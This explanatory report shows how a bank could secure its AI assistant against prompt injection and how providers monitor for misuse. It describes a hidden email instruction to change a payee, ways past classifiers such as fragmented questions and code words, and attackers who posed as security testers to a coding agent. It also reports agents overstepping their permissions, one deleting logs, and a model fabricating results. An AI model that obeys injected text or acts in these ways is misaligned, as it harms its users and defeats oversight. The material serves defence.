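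In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas hidden instructions in an email or other material let a stranger attack through the user's assistant. Some researchers blur this difference by calling instructions typed by the user "direct" prompt injection and hidden instructions "indirect". If a bank has set its assistant's permissions properly, a customer who jailbreaks it can still reach only her own accounts. A stranger who injects instructions through her email can use her permissions, for example to change a payee. Refusal training does little to stop this, because changing a payee is an ordinary request.

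Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. In a database query, the programmer can fix the command first, and the database then treats whatever a user types as data. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

He compares it to an older problem, the "confused deputy", in which a program with more rights than its user is tricked into using them. The author of an email can't change the customer's payees but the assistant can, so the author tries to get the assistant to do it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A model can't reliably make this check, so David C calls it "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage. One rule he recommends is that a model reading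 text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

### Limiting what the assistant can read and do

The bank should check a customer's current access rights at every search, before the assistant retrieves a document, since the customer may have recently left a joint account. The search software takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the conversation, and returns only documents that customer may see.

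A weaker design searches every record and tells the model to keep other people's records secret. This is dangerous because the model can still reveal them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually revealed every secret the testers had embedded, even with their default safety settings on. Withholding other people's records from the model prevents it from revealing them.

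Each agent also needs its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name. The agencies recommend separate keys for each agent, credentials that expire when the job ends, and a fresh permission check at every request. If permissions are checked only at startup, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.

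At the bank, a credential might let the assistant, acting for customer 4417, read that customer's payees for ten minutes. The payee service would refuse requests to read another customer's records or change a payee, and any request made after the credential expires.

Tools should be equally narrow. A tool that freezes one of the logged-in customer's cards is much safer than one that runs any command on the card database, even if the bank intends to use both only for freezing cards. The agencies give the example of an update agent that can write to every file on a company's computers. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

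Some actions need a person's confirmation because nobody can undo them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed news reports of an assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. No attacker was involved, so confirmation is useful against a model's own errors as well as against prompt injection.

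Finally, the bank's software should treat everything the model writes as untrusted. It should check that an amount is a number within the customer's limit, and should never run the model's text as a command. In the tests on embedded secrets, the only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before delivery, which let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such code works well when developers can specify exactly what to look for, such as a particular secret, but it can't detect every misleading sentence.

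### A hidden instruction to change a payee

A customer forwards an email that appears to come from her builder and asks the assistant when the invoice is due. A criminal wrote the email and hid text in it instructing the assistant to replace the builder's saved account number with the criminal's.

| Step | Permission that limits it | What remains if the model is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the email | None, since it needs the text to answer | The model may attempt anything its tools allow |
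| It looks up the builder's details | Retrieval covers only this customer's records | The model sees her payees, but nobody else's |
| It tries to change the account number | Once an email enters the conversation, the software issues only read-only credentials | The payee service refuses, but the attempt may recur in a later conversation |
| It asks for the change after the customer returns to managing payees | The app shows the old and new numbers and waits for her confirmation | She may approve without checking |
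| She pays the builder | The bank delays the first large payment to a changed account | She may lose a smaller payment, or fail to notice in time |
| The assistant replies to her | Software removes outside links and unfamiliar account numbers | The reply may still claim that the builder has changed banks |

The read-only credential is the strongest of these controls because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the attack. It applies David C's rule, since a stranger who emails the customer has no right to change her payees. It also makes the assistant less useful, because a customer who wants to pay an invoice straight from an email has to use the app's payment form.

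The confirmation screen must take both account numbers from the payee service, not from the assistant's description, because the model could describe a fraudulent change as a spelling correction. The app should also report every completed change separately. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that users usually see only an agent's final answer, which may not mention a harmful action.

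The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. If the assistant tells the customer that her builder has a new account, she may enter the account number herself, using her own login and full authority. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that controls on actions do nothing about harmful text. The bank could add a fixed warning to any answer based on an email, and advise customers to call a payee on a known phone number before changing account details.

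### How filters hold up against adaptive attackers

Some defences filter outside text for hidden instructions before the model reads it. Others mark that text as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it. All of these rely on a model or a list of suspicious phrases to recognize an attack that the attacker can keep rewording.

Developers usually test such defences on a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead used attacks adapted to each defence. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the study covered 12 published defences, and human testers got past all of them.

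Newer results show a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested both against several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used a subset of 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so neither figure predicts how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

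Leading models are vulnerable too. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 of these models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often would not have.

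A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection from a criminal who can send many emails. Narisetty and colleagues cite a separate test from Anthropic of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Filters and training are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and make the others try harder. But the bank should not give the assistant a permission that is safe only if the filter works.

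### CaMeL and separation by design

Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Simon Willison proposed an early version with two language models, of which only one can use tools. In March 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works:

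1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program that lists the steps and the tools to use.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside content and extracts values such as a date.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's security policies.

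If the customer asks when the invoice is due, the program has one step to read the email and another to return the date. Hidden text in the email can make the quarantined model give the wrong date, but it can't add a step that changes a payee.

The policies become essential if she asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The program then takes an account number from the email, and a criminal can supply a false one without hiding any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data in this way. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no policies. Normal policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because the software lost some of the tags. The strictest version stopped every attack, but complete policies are much harder to write for a real system than for a test.

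The bank could use such a policy to block any payment to an account number taken from an email unless the number matches a saved payee. This would stop the false invoice, but it would also hold up a legitimate first payment to a new builder until the customer confirmed it.

### What separation costs

The standard test for these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as a bank and an office, and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL originally completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its stated scope succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens, which raises the cost of each request. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

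In a later test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw's own system completed 59. Differences in the setup may explain part of the gap between CaMeL's 30% and the original 77%. CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it does badly if the tool descriptions don't specify the output's format.

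CaMeL reduces task success less with stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, supplied those formats and tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found a gap in the protection when several agents work together. If one agent reads an email and puts its summary into a request to a second agent, the second treats the whole request as trusted, including any of the email's instructions left in the summary. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. All the remaining successful attacks passed from one agent to another in this way. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data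 through separate channels, and none of the attacks succeeded against it. If the bank gives email and payments to different agents, it needs the same separation between them.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that separation is no longer necessary, because the attacks were fixed in advance. The same caution applies to CaMeL's own scores. Narisetty and colleagues found no standardized, independent adaptive testing of defences that control actions.

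Researchers have begun to test Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. On a small open-weight model, it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. In the banking tasks, the adapted attack succeeded slightly more often than the standard one (3.7% against 1.9%), but the difference was within the variation between runs. But Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers work for a company that builds such tools, they tried one kind of adapted attack, and their work has not been peer-reviewed.

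Separation has a more basic limit when users want the agent to follow instructions in a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. With policies off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, which let the attack in. An information-flow rule can't distinguish a harmful payment from a legitimate one if the user has asked the agent to make whatever payments the document specifies.

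The bank can accept these drawbacks more easily than a company selling a general-purpose agent, because its customers need a limited set of actions and it can write a policy for each. It could sensibly use separation for any request that combines outside text with payments or payees, and ordinary tool calls for questions about opening hours.

### The six-agency guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two US agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

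The guidance groups the dangers into five kinds:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs.
- Design and configuration risks include unreviewed components and weak barriers between agents.
- Behaviour risks include an agent that reaches its goal in a harmful way, such as turning off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections that let one agent's failure spread to others.
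- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an error.

Its recommendations cover an agent's design, development, deployment and operation. Organizations should start with little autonomy and extend it as evidence accumulates, and agents should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their own logs. The agencies want organizations to include all this in their existing cyber security work rather than run it as a separate program.

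The guidance recommends a good set of controls, including prompt injection filters, a second agent that checks new tasks, and fixed limits on access, but it doesn't rank them. The adaptive tests suggest that the bank should put the fixed limits first. The low-risk rule also needs interpretation. Freezing a card is easy to reverse and could reasonably count as low-risk, but changing a payee could cost a customer her savings, so under this guidance the assistant should at most prepare the change for her to make herself.

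### When people approve everything

The agencies recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. Narisetty and colleagues raise the problem of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests learn to click yes. They add that asking a person gives the attacker a new target to deceive.

The objection holds for frequent approvals. Suppose the bank's customers face 1,000 fraudulent requests a year. If the assistant asks for confirmation 20 million times, only one request in 20,000 is fraudulent, and almost every customer learns that checking is a waste of time. If it asks only about new or changed payees, say 200,000 times, one in 200 is fraudulent, and customers see the confirmation screen rarely enough to notice it.

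The bank can therefore let the assistant take reversible actions without asking and offer an undo button. For a changed payee, the screen could require the customer to type the last four digits of the new account number, taken from a source other than the email. That takes more effort than clicking yes, but few customers change payees often. The agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an injected instruction could otherwise cause the agent to treat approval as unnecessary.

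The bank should also measure how well approvals work. It could send staff realistic test requests that they should reject, and count how many they approve. If they approve nearly all of them, the bank should remove the permission or add a limit that doesn't depend on staff attention, such as the delay on the first large payment to a changed account.

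## Monitoring for misuse

Misuse monitoring means examining how people use a model in order to find and stop those who use it to cause harm. Narrow permissions keep a bank's AI assistant from moving money for a criminal, but they don't keep it from writing text for him. He can become a customer, log in, ask for a letter about a "suspended card" in the bank's style, and send it to a thousand pensioners.

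The bank's drift monitoring checks whether a model's performance has changed, and its security monitoring checks whether someone has broken in. Neither would catch the scam letter, because the customer is an authorized user and the system is working as designed.

Some specialists treat misuse as a security matter. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), sorts monitoring into six categories, with drift under functionality and both misuse and attacks under security. McGregor, in slides published by NIST, argues that if a hosted model is not supposed to serve a request, then serving it is a security incident. This view is useful in a company that has a security team but no misuse team, because the security team will at least take the case. But it covers only requests that the company thought to forbid,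 and a polite letter about a suspended card may break no rule that software can check. For its own incident response guidance, NIST planned separate workstreams for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction, according to its slides *AI Incident Management*.

### From alarm to ban

A provider that monitors for misuse typically works in layers, from checks that take a fraction of a second to investigations that take days:

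1. Classifiers check each request and answer in real time. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, here harmful and harmless, and it can stop an answer before the user has read it.
2. Staff, or a slower and more capable model, later review a sample of conversations. The sample should include some that no classifier flagged, because those may contain kinds of misuse that nobody had thought of.
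3. Software groups activity by account and over time, and links accounts that share a payment card, a network address or a pattern of requests.
4. Human investigators read the suspicious cases, work out what the user is doing and look for related accounts.
5. The provider acts. It can warn the user, restrict what the account may do, ban the account, or refer the case to the police or another authority.

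A provider should require more evidence for actions that would do more harm if they were mistaken. A mistaken warning briefly annoys the user, but a mistaken ban can stop a business from working, and a mistaken referral gives the police an innocent person's conversations. The evidence required before acting should also depend on urgency. If a user is breaking into a hospital's network, the provider should suspend the account before finishing its investigation.

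### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95 of the 100. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 is harmful.

Reading the flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or a full working day for 210 people. Banning every flagged user without review would shut out as many as 10,000 innocent people to stop 95 harmful conversations.

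The usual remedy is to run a second check on the conversations the first one flags. Suppose the second check has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's. It would flag about 86 of the 95 harmful conversations and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Four people could read these 186 conversations in a day, and nearly half would be harmful. However, the second check would miss about nine harmful conversations, in addition to the five the first check missed.

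The calculation fails if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both are language models trained on the same examples, and both react to any mention of poison. A crime novelist who sets off the first will probably set off the second. If the second check wrongly keeps 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, 3,000 harmless conversations remain, and only about 3% of the conversations flagged by both are harmful. A provider should measure the second check's false-alarm rate on conversations that the first has already flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary traffic will be much too low.

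A second check that reviews only the conversations flagged by the first cannot catch harmful ones the first missed. A provider could instead run both checks on every conversation and act when either flags it, but this helps less if both checks miss the same harmful conversations. Suppose the first check misses 5% of harmful conversations and the second misses 10%. Together they would miss 0.5% if their misses were independent, but 5% if the second missed every harmful conversation that the first did.

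### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its real-time filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. In the paper's chemical example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and answers for each rule. Software then translates and rewords the samples and wraps some in known jailbreaks. The team trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and retrain the classifiers.

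The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a trick that works once would be of little use. The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a problem.

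The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The team then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks about chemical weapons. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Because people attacked only the prototype, the study did not show that one version could both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse harmless requests.

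Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways past a system of this design. In one, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful question through harmless text, such as a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in code words, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings, so the answer looks innocent to a classifier that reads only the answer. Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together.

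That approach worked better but cost 50% more to run, so the team added a cheap check before it. In the final system, a probe like the one that screens requests to Claude Fable scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Testers tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the usual detail.

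| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attack queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

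The reduction in compute is large and convincing. The gain in protection is less certain because it is estimated from very few flaws. If the final system were no safer than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attack queries, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, but the fairer comparison is with the 0.073% they measured when they reran the older design.

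In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Testers in the same program had also found none for the two-classifier system, but experts outside the program later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The study's results also suggest that the probe and a separate classifier share fewer errors than two separate classifiers do. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. This is probably because the probe reads the model's internal activity, while both classifiers read the text.

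These results are about weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly distinct from ordinary chemistry and biology. The bank can infer little from them about detecting scam letters, because a fraudulent letter about a suspended card can match a genuine one word for word, and the classifier has no information about who will send it.

### Patterns across conversations

An account's history can provide evidence of misuse that a single message lacks. For example, if a classifier has an independent 20% chance of flagging each of a scammer's requests, it has a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of 30.

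Long histories also produce false alarms. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate per conversation, a harmless customer who has 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so a rule that acts on any flag would punish heavy users. Requiring five flags would reduce that chance to about 0.4% if the errors were independent, but errors for the same person often aren't. A security researcher or a toxicologist asks about the same dangerous subjects every day and may collect five flags in a morning, so five flags should lead to an investigation, not an automatic ban.

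A provider also needs to know what people are doing across millions of accounts, including things that no classifier looks for. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this without having staff read the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, describes its steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of what the user asked for and leaves out names and other personal details.
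2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It drops clusters with too few conversations, for example under 50, or too few users.
4. Another model grades each cluster's summary for privacy, from 1 if it contains names or other identifying details to 5 if it contains only general ones.

An analyst using Clio might see that requests for letters about suspended cards had tripled in a week, then look for the accounts responsible. Clio would be much less useful for finding 100 harmful conversations among 10 million. If those conversations concern many different subjects, each cluster is too small to keep under the rule that protects individual users, so rare crimes stay hidden. Rao and colleagues also note that the tool cannot establish what a user intended.

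A minimum cluster size protects privacy only if the accounts in the cluster belong to unconnected people. Someone who opened 49 accounts and imitated a target's conversations could, in principle, get a summary of a cluster in which only the target's information was new to them. The remaining protection would be the two language models that remove and check personal details, and either can make a mistake.

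### What threat reports show

Developers publish reports on some of the misuse they stop. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

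The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude without the overall plan. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. The model also fabricated some results and reported obtaining passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down.

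The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. The report gives no start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took, but some intrusions had already succeeded by then.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which had already done serious damage. A group the company links to Russian espionage stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, criminals stole a business customer's API key, the secret code that gives the customer's software access to a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A check of the account name alone would have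 shown a legitimate customer during that time.

Anthropic reports that the only misuse case involving its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, was illicit model copying. It says the models' safeguards greatly reduce what they will do in harmful cyber tasks, which may well explain why it found only one case. But Fable had been available only since June, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

Threat reports can't show what share of misuse a provider catches, because a hundred published cases could be most of the total or a tiny part of it. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its reports because they were notable or new, and that they are not typical.

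To estimate how much misuse they miss, providers could have trusted testers stage misuse from ordinary accounts and count how often the monitors detect it. They could also compare two detection methods that work separately. Suppose one finds 50 malicious accounts, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second method has then found 40% of the accounts the first one found. If it finds the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 100 in total, and the two methods together have missed about 30. This estimate will be too low if both methods miss the same kinds of account.

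### Copying a model through queries

Some of the largest cases that monitoring has found involve distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. It is normal for developers to distill their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude this way through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

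The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Many of the requests also looked harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full. The campaigns stood out when the company compared accounts. Tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow skill, came from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods or sent their traffic at synchronized times.

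Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Even so, the campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges. When a new Claude model came out, nearly half of the accounts' traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

According to ThePrint, Anthropic had reported attacks from seven China-based laboratories by September and called one that it linked to Alibaba the largest. That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning that names six companies and dates the activity to late 2024 or earlier, more than a year before Anthropic's February report. Anthropic may have known about some of this activity well before it published anything.

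Outsiders can't fully check these accusations because the underlying records are private. Anthropic attributes the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata (such as a request's time and origin) and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and used the same article to argue for export controls on chips. The three laboratories had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February claims. China has since rejected such allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The evidence of coordinated mass use is detailed and plausible, but readers have to take more on trust about who ordered it.

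### Ways around monitoring

In the espionage case, the attackers hid harmful work by splitting it into tasks that each looked legitimate. A provider can counter this by examining account activity over days, if it can link the accounts the attackers used.

The pieces may also go to different companies. A scammer could have one provider's model write the letter, another's build the fake login page, and an open-weight model on his own computer handle anything the others refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how Claude is used. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies they accuse spread their work across providers and platforms so that nobody would see all of it from one place.

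Zero data retention removes most of the later layers of monitoring. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but reviewers have no conversation to read afterwards, and investigators can't search past conversations for a newly recognized pattern. The provider may still have billing records and request counts, which could reveal a sudden flood of traffic but not a handful of dangerous questions. OpenAI's policy of sometimes restricting its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention is reasonable because the provider has fewer chances to correct a classifier's mistake.

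Resellers hide their users' identities from the model provider. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests made to copy its models with those of unrelated customers. When the company banned one account, another replaced it. Some intermediaries automatically disguise information about their users, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. A provider that blocks an entire reseller may also cut off customers who did nothing wrong.

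Account monitoring does not detect developers who buy logs of other people's past conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought such logs, which came from legitimate accounts. The conversations were ordinary when they took place, so the provider had nothing to detect.

The bank is also an intermediary, so its supplier may see every request from the assistant as coming from the bank, and a scammer's 30 requests would be hard to spot among millions. Only the bank can connect them to one login, so it needs its own monitoring even if the supplier's is excellent. It could also attach to each request a random code assigned to the customer. The supplier could then report a suspicious code, without learning the customer's name, instead of suspending the whole assistant.

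### Privacy and false accusations

The objection to monitoring is that a company examines conversations in which people discuss their health, money and marriages. Even metadata can reveal who a user is. Anthropic used it to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and the same method would work on a journalist or a political dissident.

Deciding how long to keep conversations is hard. Stored conversations can leak, but according to MeriTalk, participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents pointed out that investigators need prompts, outputs and records of tool use, even though these may contain sensitive information. Providers have mainly responded by offering zero retention to some customers, which protects only those customers. A better compromise would be to delete most conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for a fixed period, long enough to complete an investigation.

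Developers reply to concerns about access that software does most of the reading. Clio gives analysts summaries instead of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues collected the harmless examples for their classifiers from contractors instead of real users. These practices reduce the number of people who see private text, but somebody still has to read the conversation before a serious decision such as a ban. The provider should limit that work to a small team, log each time a member opens a conversation, and have someone outside the team check the log.

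Developers have said least about appeals. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little information on how developers respond to policy violations, or whether they give users reasons or a way to appeal. Even after the second check in the earlier example, 100 of the 186 remaining conversations were harmless. Investigators will clear many of the users in those conversations, but not all. The users most at risk are probably those whose honest work resembles an attack, such as the bank's fraud team asking how fake login pages work.

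Providers should give banned users a reason specific enough to answer, but without details that would teach an attacker how to avoid detection. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. Providers should also publish how many bans they reverse. That number would leave out false accusations that were never appealed, but it would give outsiders a first measure of how often monitoring is wrong.

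NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This would make mistakes harder to correct, because a customer wrongly suspected of copying might not notice the change and so couldn't appeal it. For a business that relies on accurate answers, an open suspension would do less harm than secretly degraded output. The agencies' other suggestions carry less risk, such as watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce.

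### Sharing information about misuse

Attackers spread their work across companies, so providers can catch more of it by sharing what they know. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, distinguishes this ongoing sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, runs channels through which AI developers share information about weaknesses such as new jailbreaks, threats such as the technical traces of an attack, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

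Sharing information has already helped with attribution. In some of the copying cases, other companies had seen the same actors behave the same way on their own platforms. Anthropic now gives technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, which might include the network addresses that a group of fraudulent accounts used.

The obstacles to sharing information about misuse are mostly legal and commercial. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and that its promises to business customers may forbid sharing. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. In its slides, the FMF cautions against designing an exchange so that an informal warning accidentally creates a legal duty to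 report, presumably because companies would then share less.

Sharing can also spread a false accusation. If one provider wrongly bans the bank's fraud team and others copy the ban, the team loses access to all of their tools. A company that receives a shared indicator should respond by reviewing its own evidence, and the sender should issue a correction if an appeal succeeds.

NIST's work on monitoring has so far identified more problems than it has solved. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, an immature system for sharing information, and little tracking of whether users break a provider's terms. They based these findings on workshop participants' views and the literature, and did not test any monitoring method. The draft of NIST AI 800-1 recommends that developers monitor for misuse after release, but it is still unfinished.

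NIST may issue more specific guidance. According to MeriTalk, it plans to update its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST would also examine what AI systems need to log and how companies should share technical evidence. The plan sets no deadlines.

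## Updating, withdrawing and responding to incidents

When monitoring uncovers a new kind of misuse, the bank has to change its assistant, often quickly, and a hurried change can introduce another fault. To change it safely, the team first has to know exactly what is running.

### What counts as a version

A release of the fraud model is one model file and the code that serves it. A release of the assistant is a combination of weights, system prompt, document index, tools, filters and settings, and its answers depend on all of them. The bank therefore needs one version number for the whole combination. An imaginary record for release 41 could look like this:

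| Part | What the record holds | What the bank retests after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model | Name, dated version and the date of the bank's last full test | Everything |
| Fine-tuning | The supplier's identifier for the tuned version, and the hash of the training examples | Everything |
| System prompt | Hash of the text, with the names of its editor and approver | Past cases and safeguards |
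| Document index | Snapshot date, list of documents and version of the search software | Fee questions and access rights |
| Tools | Version and permissions of each tool | Every action the assistant can take, and prompt injection |
| Filters | Rules, classifier version and thresholds | Safeguards, plus a sample of harmless requests |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and reasoning effort | Past cases and safeguards |

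The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends similar inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies. It also advises organizations to decide in advance who may put new weights into production.

If each of the seven parts has a current and a previous version, there are 128 possible combinations, and the bank may have tested only two of them. Restoring last month's prompt while keeping this month's tools would create a third, untested combination. The bank should treat it as a new release, even though each part has been used before.

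Full testing after every change would be impractical, since the bank may correct a page about opening hours several times a week. For an edit like that, a few automated checks are enough. The bank should write down which changes need only these checks and count them, because ten small prompt edits can add up to a large change. California's law on frontier models, *California SB 53* (2025), makes a similar distinction. Developers must publish a report before they release a "substantially modified" model, and large developers must describe how they decide when a model has changed that much.

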